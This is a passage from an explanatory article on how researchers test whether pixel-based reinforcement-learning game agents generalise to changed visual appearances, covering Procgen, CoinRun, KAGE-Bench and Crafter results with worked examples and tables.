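# Testing whether game-playing reinforcement-learning agents cope with changed visual appearances

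## Background: agents that learn from pixels, generated games and changes of appearance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Video games are a standard testing ground for it because they provide a picture, a few buttons and a score. An agent that plays well may depend on details of the picture that have nothing to do with the game. Researchers test for this by changing how trees, enemies or backgrounds look while keeping the rules the same. They then compare the trained agent's score on the mix of looks it trained on with its score on a different mix.

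### How an agent learns a game from images

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and picks an action. The game then advances and gives the agent a numerical reward, which might be 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. An episode runs from the reset of the game to its natural end, such as the loss of the last life. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into probabilities over actions, and its *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode.

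Researchers often discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents for Atari games usually train on the discounted sum, while researchers score them on the undiscounted one. It therefore helps to check which sum a results table reports.

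A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Agents usually process it with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image so that each filter can detect the same pattern at every position. Early layers respond to edges and small patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns the image into a vector of numbers, which the rest of the policy uses to choose an action. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) writes this as z = f(o), where o is the observation, f is the encoder and z is the vector. The rest of the policy receives only z, so the agent cannot treat two images differently if they produce the same vector.

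The article *Understanding RL Vision* analyses one such network, trained on CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The network takes a single image and outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The third of its five convolutional layers contained detectors for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations, enough to pick out the game's few visual patterns. At one point the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, and the agent's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. An encoder that relies on colour shortcuts like these is vulnerable to changes in colour.

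Work on generated games usually trains agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes over the recorded play, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of actions that turned out worse. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, commonly 20% in either direction, so that one batch of play does not badly damage the policy.

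### From fixed games to generated levels

For years the main test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Its emulator is deterministic: every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which follows the best trajectory it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. The experimenters then introduced "sticky actions", a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. (Memorising did not pay everywhere. On Freeway the Brute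 managed 1.1 points to DQN's 32.2 even without the disturbance.)

Sticky actions prevent agents from succeeding by replaying a fixed sequence of button presses, but they don't change the game itself. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) objected that agents still encounter nearly identical situations repeatedly. To address this, they introduced Procgen, a suite of games that uses *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm creates the game content from random numbers rather than a designer making it by hand. A *level* is one generated instance of a game. It is determined by a number called the level seed, so changing the seed produces a new level.

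Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, where completing each level led to the next, to show how fixed content can hide a failure to generalize. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The number of training levels also matters a great deal. In *Understanding RL Vision*, two agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% and 64% of unseen ones, while agents trained on 100,000 levels completed just over 99% of unseen ones.

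However, a generator varies only what it is programmed to vary. CoinRun creates a new layout for every level but draws it using a small set of images, so an agent can master unseen layouts without ever seeing an unfamiliar-looking enemy. Testing whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar appearances requires separating the game from its appearance.

### One hidden game, several renderings

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for changes of appearance, formally separates a game's appearance from the rest of the game. A hidden state s contains everything that matters for play, such as the positions of the player and the obstacles. A transition rule P gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function r gives the reward. A rendering function O_ξ turns the hidden state into pixels, where ξ stands for the appearance settings.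 In a purely visual test, the hidden states, P and r stay fixed and only O_ξ changes.

Write J(π; ξ) for the return that a policy π collects on average when the game has appearance ξ. Its score under a mix of appearances D is the average over that mix:

J(π; D) = average of J(π; ξ), with ξ drawn from D

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between two such scores of the same policy:

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_eval)

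A positive gap means the agent did worse on the evaluation mix. Zelezetsky and colleagues take the absolute value instead, which hides whether the agent did better or worse. Either way, readers need to see both scores as well as the gap, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

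For example, imagine a game in which the player walks through a forest and earns a point for each tree it cuts down. Trees are red or blue, but their colour doesn't affect the game. Suppose a trained agent, standing in front of a tree, swings the axe with probability 0.95 if the tree is red and 0.40 if it is blue. The hidden state is the same in both cases, so recolouring the forest from red to blue amounts to replacing a player who swings 95% of the time with one who swings 40% of the time. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for policies that act on the current image alone, the performance gap between two appearances equals the difference in return between the two behaviours they induce in the same hidden game. So when a change of appearance lowers the score, the agent must be acting differently in some hidden states, and an investigator can look for them.

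### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the agent trains on 200 levels of the forest game in which 90% of trees are red and 10% are blue. An experimenter can then change three things.

| Change | Levels in the evaluation | Trees in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| New levels | New seeds, same generator | 90% red, 10% blue |
| Frequency shift | Same as in training | 10% red, 90% blue |
| Unseen-appearance shift | Same as in training | Green |

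Kirk and colleagues treat all of these as changes in the probability distribution over the settings that define a level, but the three changes test different abilities. New levels test whether the agent learned to play or memorised layouts. A *frequency shift* changes how often each appearance variant occurs, but every variant in the evaluation also occurred in training. An *unseen-appearance shift* introduces variants that never occurred in training. An experimenter who uses new seeds and new colours together cannot tell which of them caused a drop in score without also having the score on new seeds with the old colours.

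For a frequency shift the gap reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose for the moment that each level has trees of one colour only, and that the agent scores 9 in red forests and 5 in blue ones. It scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 on the training mix and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 on the evaluation mix, a gap of 3.2. The same number comes from multiplying the change in the share of red levels by the difference between the two colour scores:

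Δ = (0.9 − 0.1) × (9 − 5) = 3.2

An agent that plays equally well with both colours has no gap under any mix. Otherwise, the gap depends on how much worse the agent plays with one colour and how far the experimenter changed the proportions, so gaps from tests with different mixes are not directly comparable.

### What good training guarantees

J* is the best achievable return in the forest game. A policy that reaches J* in both red and blue forests averages J* under every mix of the two, so a frequency shift cannot lower its return. If both colours occur in training, a policy that reaches J* on the training mix must also reach it on each colour separately, since a shortfall on either would pull the average below J*. A drop in return under a frequency shift therefore means that learning was incomplete, because the agent had not reached J* even on the training mix.

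This argument assumes that a single policy can be optimal for every variant. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose this as a design rule for benchmarks and give random textures as a change that follows it. The rule's requirement for images follows from a condition that Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, call block structure, which requires each observation to determine the hidden state that produced it. If blue trees looked exactly like a poisonous blue bush, no policy acting on the image could respond correctly to both, and the best compromise would depend on which was more common.

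The same thing happens when the varied property is invisible and does affect the game. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that may be icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A car trained mostly on ice will drive too slowly in fair weather, and more training would not fix this because driving slowly is the correct policy for the roads it trained on. Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often each setting appears does not change the optimal policy if the agent can determine the varied property from what it has observed and both distributions cover the same settings. Tree colour is an easier case still, because it makes no difference to the best action even before the tree comes into view.

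An agent can fail on a rare appearance and still get a nearly perfect training score. Suppose blue forests make up 1% of levels, and an agent scores 10 in red forests and 0 in blue ones. It averages 9.9 out of 10 in training, but only 0.1 on a mix with 99% blue forests. PPO learns from the agent's own play, where blue forests are just as rare, so training does little to correct the failure.

Varying colours from tree to tree adds a further complication. In a level with ten trees, each independently blue with probability 0.1, all ten are blue about once in ten billion levels. Raising that probability to 0.9 makes about 35% of levels all blue. This still counts as a frequency shift, because every variant in the evaluation occurred in training, but in practice the agent has never seen an all-blue forest. An agent that responds to one tree at a time will cope, but one that relies on a red tree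 somewhere in view may not.

There is no comparable guarantee for green trees, which never appear in training. One policy might cut down anything shaped like a tree, and another might cut down anything upright that is red or blue. Both reach J* in training, and more training on red and blue trees would not favour either one. Jiang and colleagues exclude such settings from their result because a policy that is optimal in training can perform poorly in situations that have zero probability in training.

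*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this ambiguity arises in a simplified control problem. Each observation contains the hidden state twice, once through a fixed transformation and once through one that changes from level to level. A controller trained on one level can use the fixed copy, the changing copy or a blend of the two and score equally well, but only a controller that uses the fixed copy alone still works on other levels. In a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the part of the controller that uses the changing copy, so some overfitting is unavoidable.

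In a network that plays from pixels, the corresponding problem occurs in the encoder. Zelezetsky and colleagues describe failures on new visuals as cases where the encoder's vectors move outside the region that training covered densely. The policy still produces an action there, which may happen to be right, but training never corrected it. An agent that fails on green trees may therefore have learned everything it could from its training.

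An agent can score well in training without learning to read the terrain. Song and colleagues examined agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded for moving right. Maps of which pixels influenced the agents highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures, all of which change as the player advances. They then trained an agent with everything except the scoreboard hidden, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When they instead blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between training runs.

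## Choosing what changes between training and evaluation

An experimenter can test generalisation in a generated game in two ways. One is to train an agent on some levels and evaluate it on others, with the generator determining how the new levels differ. This is easy to set up and shows whether the agent memorised its training levels. The other is to keep the game the same and change one chosen part of its appearance, such as the background. This takes more work but shows which part of the picture the agent depends on.

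### Holding out levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of the first kind. The player gets a reward only for collecting the coin at the end of the level. An episode ends when the player collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

The experimenters trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new random level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with fewer levels saw each of them more often. The experimenters repeated each condition five times, with a fresh set of levels each time. They then measured how often the agents reached the coin over 10,000 episodes, with no further learning. They used a small network with three convolutional layers and a deeper one.

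| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| No limit | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

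Both networks start with a gap of about 33 percentage points between their scores on training levels and new levels, and both gaps nearly vanish by 16,000 training levels. The deeper network closes its gap by improving on new levels while keeping its training score. About a third of the reduction in the small network's gap comes from its training score falling by 10 points, because it can no longer memorise so many levels. Judged by the gap alone, the two networks would look about equally good at 16,000 levels, although the deeper one completes 98% of new levels and the small one 88%.

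CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in Procgen. The Procgen version is harder because it no longer paints the player's speed into a corner of the image, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Procgen's standard test trains an agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. Both modes draw the evaluation levels from the generator's full range of levels.

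In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels for the standard test because agents are just starting to generalise at around that number. The gap on the standard test therefore depends partly on that choice, because the same agent would show a smaller gap if it were trained on more levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agent played badly on both the training and test levels.

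### Why the gap mixes texture with layout

Procgen's generator chooses the images for objects and backgrounds as well as the layout, so a new seed can change all of them together. In Ninja, a Procgen game about jumping across narrow ledges, bombs, platforms and backgrounds differ between levels (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023, *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*). If an agent misses a jump in a new level, the cause could be an unfamiliar arrangement of ledges, an unfamiliar background, or both. The gap between training and evaluation scores combines all these kinds of failure. Their proportions also differ from game to game, because some games draw on a larger pool of images than others.

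Changing the layout alone can produce a large gap between training and evaluation scores. The CoinRun study included a second game, RandomMazes, where every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, so mazes can differ little in appearance. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Agents needed about 128,000 training mazes to close the gap. A reader could not tell from the two percentages alone that texture had almost nothing to do with the drop.

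A small gap is also weak evidence that an agent can handle new textures, because after playing 500 levels it has probably seen most of the generator's images.

### The case against seeds alone, and the case for held-out levels

Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely entirely on this kind of generation. They distinguish black-box generators, where the researcher supplies only a seed, from controllable environments, where the researcher sets the properties of a level directly. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 used black-box generation, some alongside direct controls. With seeds alone, the only real choice is how many levels to train on. To measure the effect of a single factor, a researcher must label the generated levels afterwards or take the generator apart, and setting a factor is usually harder than reading off its value. Kirk and colleagues conclude that purely seed-based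 benchmarks measure overall generalisation and make it hard to work on any specific weakness.

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method meant to make an encoder represent factors such as colour and position separately. Checking this requires sets of images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. The researchers could not fix individual factors in Procgen, so for Procgen they could not measure whether the method had separated the factors and reported only scores on new levels.

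Direct control also lets an experimenter test new combinations. Suppose the forest game has red trees on grass and blue trees on snow during training, and the evaluation puts red trees on snow. The agent has seen red trees and snow before, but never together. With seeds alone, an experimenter would struggle to guarantee that a combination was new. Kirk and colleagues expect such combinations to be easier than values that never occurred in training. They expect the hardest case to be a new value of a factor that has no natural order, such as a new colour scheme, and see no reason to expect a standard agent to respond correctly to it. This fits the earlier argument about green trees.

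Kirk and colleagues still want held-out levels to be the default evaluation throughout reinforcement learning, replacing the habit of scoring agents on their training levels. They also note that generating levels is often the only practical way to get enough different layouts. Tests of appearance need that variety too. If the forest game had a single map, an agent could learn a route through it and ignore the trees. Recolouring the trees would then have no effect on its score, and the experimenter would mistake memorisation for robustness.

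Held-out levels also make it possible to compare many methods on equal terms. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used 20 games, 4 of which the entrants had never seen. Ten finalists had their code trained for 8 million steps per game, once with unlimited levels and once with only 200, and the organisers scored the agents on 1,000 random levels. The winner of both tracks scored 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200, where 1 is roughly the best achievable score. Below first place, success with unlimited levels was a poor guide to success with 200. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200, and the team that came second with 200 came seventh with unlimited levels. Teams could enter different code in the two tracks, which may explain part of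 the difference.

### Adding controls to Procgen

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) lets researchers control more than 200 settings across Procgen's 16 games. In Leaper, a game about crossing roads and rivers, they can fix the number of lanes, where the original offers only a choice between easy and hard. The settings can differ between copies of a game running in parallel and can change from one episode to the next. The program also reports the values used in each episode, so researchers can sort scores by setting afterwards. These additions make each game step only about 10% slower.

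The categories of C-Procgen settings that Tan and colleagues list are game mechanics, rewards, the agent's abilities, the size and complexity of the map, and features specific to one game. Most of these change how the game plays. Making the player faster alters the transition rule P, and changing the value of a coin alters the reward function r, so neither change creates a purely visual test. C-Procgen is useful for holding level difficulty steady while something else varies, but swapping textures may still require editing the code that selects the images. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no standard evaluation protocol, so two studies that use C-Procgen may not be comparable.

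A smaller modification separates texture from layout. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of Procgen with two evaluations. One uses the training levels with backgrounds the agent has never seen, and the other uses new levels with the training backgrounds. This required restricting training to chosen backgrounds. In CoinRun, the agent trained with one background image, one player colour and one wall style.

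A fourth score, on new levels with new backgrounds, would complete the design. Suppose an agent scores 9 on its training levels with the training background, 8 on new levels, 7 with a new background, and 3 when both change. New levels alone lower the score by 1 point and a new background alone lowers it by 2, so the loss would be 3 if the effects simply added up. The actual loss is 6, and the extra 3 points come from the combination. The agent can cope with either change alone but not with both, which a test that changed only one at a time would miss.

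The same question arises when two visual factors change together. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) examines it in a navigation task. It keeps the task fixed, changes one appearance factor at a time to values the agent never saw in training, and tests whether the separately measured effects combine.

### KAGE-Bench: one visual factor at a time

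Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) around comparisons that change a single visual setting. The game is a side-scrolling platformer. At each step the agent sees one 128-by-128-pixel image and chooses a combination of left, right and jump. It is rewarded for covering new ground and penalized for jumping, for standing still and for each step. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the agent succeeds if it travels a distance of 490. A perfect run covers about 500, so a few pauses can make the agent fail.

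A single file holds the game's 93 settings. They cover 128 background images, 27 animated characters, moving shapes, image filters and lights. The file also contains settings for gravity and terrain, which would change the game itself, so an experimenter who writes a new test has to leave those alone. (Zelezetsky and colleagues built a similar platformer, LSP-Env, in which Zelezetsky and colleagues can change the background, for instance, without touching the movement or the reward.)

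The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of configurations. Each pair has one configuration for training and one for evaluation, and the two differ in one visual respect. Cherepanov and colleagues group the pairs into six suites:

- **Agent appearance** (5 pairs) changes the player's shape, colour or character.
- **Backgrounds** (10 pairs) changes the colour or picture behind the game.
- **Distractors** (6 pairs) adds characters or shapes that have no effect on play.
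- **Effects** (3 pairs) adds point lights to the scene.
- **Filters** (9 pairs) alters the whole image, for example its brightness, hue or sharpness.
- **Layout** (1 pair) changes the colour of the platforms from cyan to red. Despite the name, their arrangement stays the same.

For each pair, the experimenters trained ten agents with PPO for 25 million steps. They tested the agents regularly on both configurations and kept the best value each run reached on each measure. The simulator alone can run 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training runs at about 52,000 steps per second. The full set of 340 runs took about 500 processor-hours.

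### Why a visual shift acts only through behaviour

The proof that a visual gap is a gap between two behaviours in the same hidden game rests on what Cherepanov and colleagues call the *induced state policy*. An agent's policy π gives action probabilities for an image o. The induced state policy gives them for a hidden state s, by averaging over the images that the game might show in that state:

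π_ξ(a | s) = average of π(a | o), with o drawn from O_ξ(· | s)

The average covers only one image if the game always draws a state the same way, but it covers all the noisy versions if a filter adds random noise at every step.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running π on the images gives the same results as running π_ξ directly on the hidden states. At each step, the game draws an image based on the state s, and the agent draws an action based on that image. Averaging over the images gives the action probabilities π_ξ(a | s), by definition. The next state depends only on s and the action, through a rule P that is the same for every appearance. Both versions also start from the same distribution of states, so they produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability. Return, distance and success depend only on that sequence, so their averages match too.

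The result holds for both good and bad agents, but it does not guarantee that the new image still contains everything a player needs. A filter that hid the edge of a platform would also lower the score by changing the agent's behaviour, and training could not fully prevent that drop.

The proof covers only policies without memory. An agent with memory might treat a blue tree differently because it saw a red one earlier, so the current hidden state no longer determines its action probabilities. The drop still comes from changed behaviour, because P and r are the same, but the induced policy would have to depend on the history of states and actions instead of the current state.

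A similar problem arises when the game picks an appearance once per episode and keeps it. If half of all episodes have only red trees and half only blue, the agent that swings its axe with probability 0.95 at a red tree and 0.40 at a blue one has an average swing probability of 0.675. It swings at five trees in a row in 77% of red episodes and 1% of blue ones, or 39% overall, whereas independent swings at the average rate would do so only 14% of the time. To apply the theorem correctly, an experimenter must calculate the score for each colour separately and then average the scores.

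### Results by suite

The table shows the average success rate in each suite. The loss is the drop as a percentage of the training success rate, calculated from the suite averages. The last column gives the smallest and largest losses among the individual pairs.

| Suite | Pairs | Success, training | Success, evaluation | Loss | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 34.3% to 98.8% |
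| Effects (lights) | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 71.4% to 95.5% |
| Layout (platform colour) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Backgrounds | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | −1.3% to 99.0% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 0.0% to 92.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 8.3% to 31.3% |

One pair of filters raises brightness to the top of its range, and another multiplies contrast by 128, so part of the loss may come from detail that is no longer visible. Lost detail is a weaker explanation for the colour filters. Removing all colour leaves the shapes in place, yet it reduced the agents' success by 98.0%. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees reduced it by 98.8%. These agents had evidently come to rely on particular colours, much like the CoinRun network whose early layers seemed to memorise colour configurations.

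In the distractor pairs, the effect depended heavily on the details of the change. Adding ordinary animated characters to the level lowered performance by at most 1.4%. Adding a moving indigo circle to a game where the player was a teal circle lowered it by 42.4%. Adding seven shapes identical to the player lowered it by 92.0%, and in a separate series of tests, success fell steadily as the experimenters added more of these lookalikes. However, an agent might be unable to tell from a single image which of the eight identical shapes is the player. An agent without memory would then have no reliable way to play well, and the test would no longer meet the condition that one policy can be optimal under every appearance.

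### How variety in training changes the result

The background suite includes pairs of setups with similar evaluations but different training. Comparing the two setups in a pair shows how much the outcome depends on what the agent saw in training.

| Backgrounds in training | Backgrounds in evaluation | Success, training | Success, evaluation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2% |
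| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
| One image | A different image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three images | A different image | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |

In the second and third rows, agents were evaluated on the same three new colours, purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained only on black almost never succeeded on them, while agents trained on red, green and blue kept about four-fifths of their success. Agents trained on three images lost nothing on a new one (the small negative loss is well within the noise). Cherepanov and colleagues repeated the image tests with a skeleton as the player and found almost the same losses, 8.3% after one training image and −1.0% after three.

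The comparison changes both the number of backgrounds and what they contain, so it does not show that three backgrounds are enough. Red, green and blue add colour to the image, while a black background adds nothing. The fifth row suggests that what a background contains matters, since agents trained on a single image lost only 9.6% on another. A detailed picture puts many colours and edges behind the platforms, so one image may already provide much of the variety that a plain colour lacks. Training on red alone and evaluating on purple, lime and indigo would help separate the two explanations, but none of the 34 pairs does this.

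In another set of tests, agents trained on black faced a growing mix of colours: black and white, then black, white and red, and so on, with equal numbers of episodes for each colour. Their success fell with each addition. It could fall this way even if the new colours were no harder than the earlier ones, because each addition makes black episodes a smaller part of the test. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of black episodes and in no others will average 45% with two colours, 30% with three and 18% with five.

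### What a curated set of pairs can rank

Cherepanov and colleagues tried many visual settings with one PPO agent, then selected the 34 pairs to range from harmless to severe. They kept some easy pairs to check that agents could play at all. Such a set works well for comparing training methods. If two methods train on the same configurations under the same rules, their scores on each pair show which copes better with that change, and the mix of easy and hard pairs makes differences visible.

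The set is much less suited to ranking kinds of visual change. The 53.3% loss for backgrounds averages two groups of five pairs. Agents lost about 96% of their success in the pairs where they trained on black backgrounds, and about 7% in the others. Backgrounds would rank as the most damaging change if the benchmark included only the first group, and as the least damaging if it included only the second. Platform colour's rank depends on a single pair.

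The sizes of the changes are not comparable either, because no common scale relates a 180-degree hue rotation to replacing a skeleton with a clown. Milder filters would probably have moved the filter suite down the list.

Training runs also differed a lot by chance. All nine filter pairs used agents trained without filters, yet average training success ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across these groups of ten agents. Dividing by the training score partly corrects for this, because a run that never learned the game adds nothing to either score. Even so, the difference between filters and effects is too small to rank them reliably, and the effects result is based on only three pairs.

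The order of difficulty can also differ between agents. When the experimenters added one form of image augmentation to training, the loss shrank on seven of the eight hardest pairs but rose from 62.8% to 96.0% on the platform-colour pair. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating their order as a universal ranking of difficulty. To learn whether colours or lighting matter more in a particular game, an experimenter needs to choose several changes of each kind, of a size the agent could realistically meet, before seeing how the agent performs on them.

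## Setting how often each object variant appears

Most pairs in KAGE-Bench test the agent on an appearance it never saw in training. An experimenter can also vary how often an appearance occurs in training, in steps from common to rare to absent, to find out how often an agent must see it to cope with it. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) did this with seven training mixes and six kinds of agent in *An Investigation into the Open World Survival Game Crafter*.

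### The survival game Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player must eat, drink and sleep, and starts losing health if its food, water or rest reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. At night more zombies appear, and the picture becomes dark and noisy. An episode ends when the player's health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

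The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of it shows the player's surroundings, a window 9 cells wide and 7 high that covers about 1.5% of the map. The strip below shows the inventory of health, supplies, materials and tools. Each cell is only about 7 by 7 pixels. The agent has 17 actions, which include moving, sleeping, making each tool and interacting with whatever is in front of the player.

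The game rewards 22 achievements, such as drinking water or defeating a zombie. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It also loses 0.1 points for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. The agent needs wood to make a table, and a table and more wood to make a pickaxe, which lets it progress to stone, coal, iron and eventually diamond. Fourteen of the 22 achievements need wood, so an agent that cannot recognise trees will miss most of them.

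Researchers usually report the Crafter score, which runs from 0 to 100. It averages the 22 success rates on a logarithmic scale, so a first success at a hard task counts for more than another success at an easy one. Hafner's random agent scored 1.6, PPO scored 4.6 after the standard one million steps, and five human experts scored 50.5.

### Seven training mixes and one evaluation mix

In the appearance test, CrafterOODapp, trees, cows, zombies, skeletons, stone and coal each have four colour variants. The game samples a variant for each object separately, so one forest can contain all four kinds of tree. The training mixes range from 25% of each variant to 100% variant 1. Evaluation always uses equal shares of variants 2, 3 and 4, with no variant 1.

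Stanić and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for one million steps and repeated each condition with ten runs. The agents differ in their networks:

- **PPO-CNN** uses three convolutional layers that shrink the image as they process it.
- **PPO-SPCNN** uses four layers that keep the full 64-by-64 resolution. The next layer receives 262,144 numbers, which brings the network to 134 million weights.
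- **LSTM-CNN** and **LSTM-SPCNN** add a long short-term memory, a component that carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. It lets the agent retain information about things that have left the screen. (The 2022 paper calls these agents RecPPO-CNN and RecPPO-SPCNN.)
- **PPO-SA** and **PPO-CA** are the object-centric agents, which divide the image into patches and learn which patches to weigh most heavily.

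Tuning PPO's settings raised PPO-CNN's score on ordinary Crafter to 10.3, from the 4.6 Hafner reported with the same network. The higher score also made the appearance test more useful, because a score of 4.6 can't drop much when objects look different.

Each cell below gives the score on the training mix, then the score on the evaluation mix.

| Training mix | PPO-CNN | PPO-SPCNN | LSTM-CNN | LSTM-SPCNN | PPO-SA | PPO-CA |
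|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 10.7 / 11.0 | 10.7 / 11.0 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 9.7 / 9.7 | 9.9 / 9.2 |
| 52/16/16/16 | 9.9 / 10.0 | 11.1 / 11.2 | 11.5 / 11.4 | 11.1 / 11.0 | 9.6 / 10.6 | 9.4 / 9.9 |
| 76/8/8/8 | 9.9 / 9.2 | 11.5 / 10.5 | 10.7 / 10.4 | 11.6 / 10.7 | 9.8 / 9.2 | 11.3 / 10.5 |
| 88/4/4/4 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 12.2 / 10.2 | 11.5 / 10.1 | 11.3 / 9.8 | 10.5 / 9.4 | 11.2 / 9.4 |
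| 94/2/2/2 | 10.9 / 8.6 | 12.0 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 9.1 | 11.7 / 9.8 | 10.5 / 9.9 | 10.8 / 8.8 |
| 97/1/1/1 | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 11.9 / 8.2 | 12.0 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 9.3 | 10.8 / 8.8 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 10.7 / 5.8 | 11.9 / 6.8 | 11.1 / 8.0 | 10.7 / 7.6 |

The standard deviation across runs is mostly between 0.5 and 1.2, so with ten runs, a difference of a few tenths between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

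### Where the drop begins

The first six rows are frequency shifts. In the top row, the agents did about as well on the evaluation mix as on the training mix. This row is a useful control because it gives no sign that variants 2 to 4 are harder to play with than variant 1.

At 76/8/8/8, all six agents score 0.3 to 1.0 points lower in evaluation than in training. Part of this gap comes from higher training scores. Between the top row and 88/4/4/4, the agents' average training score rises by 0.9 while their average evaluation score falls by 0.6. Training probably gets easier when one variant dominates, because the agent has fewer looks to learn in its million steps.

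The evaluation scores are easier to compare across rows than the training scores, because the evaluation mix is the same in every row and the training mix is not. PPO-CNN scores 9.2, 10.0, 9.2 and 9.1 in the first four rows, and these differences are within the noise. Its score then falls to 8.6 at 94/2/2/2 and 7.3 at 97/1/1/1. For this agent, 4% exposure to each evaluation variant was about as good as 25%, and 1% was clearly too little. Stanić and colleagues put the limit of good generalisation at 16% exposure, which is also a figure for each variant, so the three together made up 48% of the objects.

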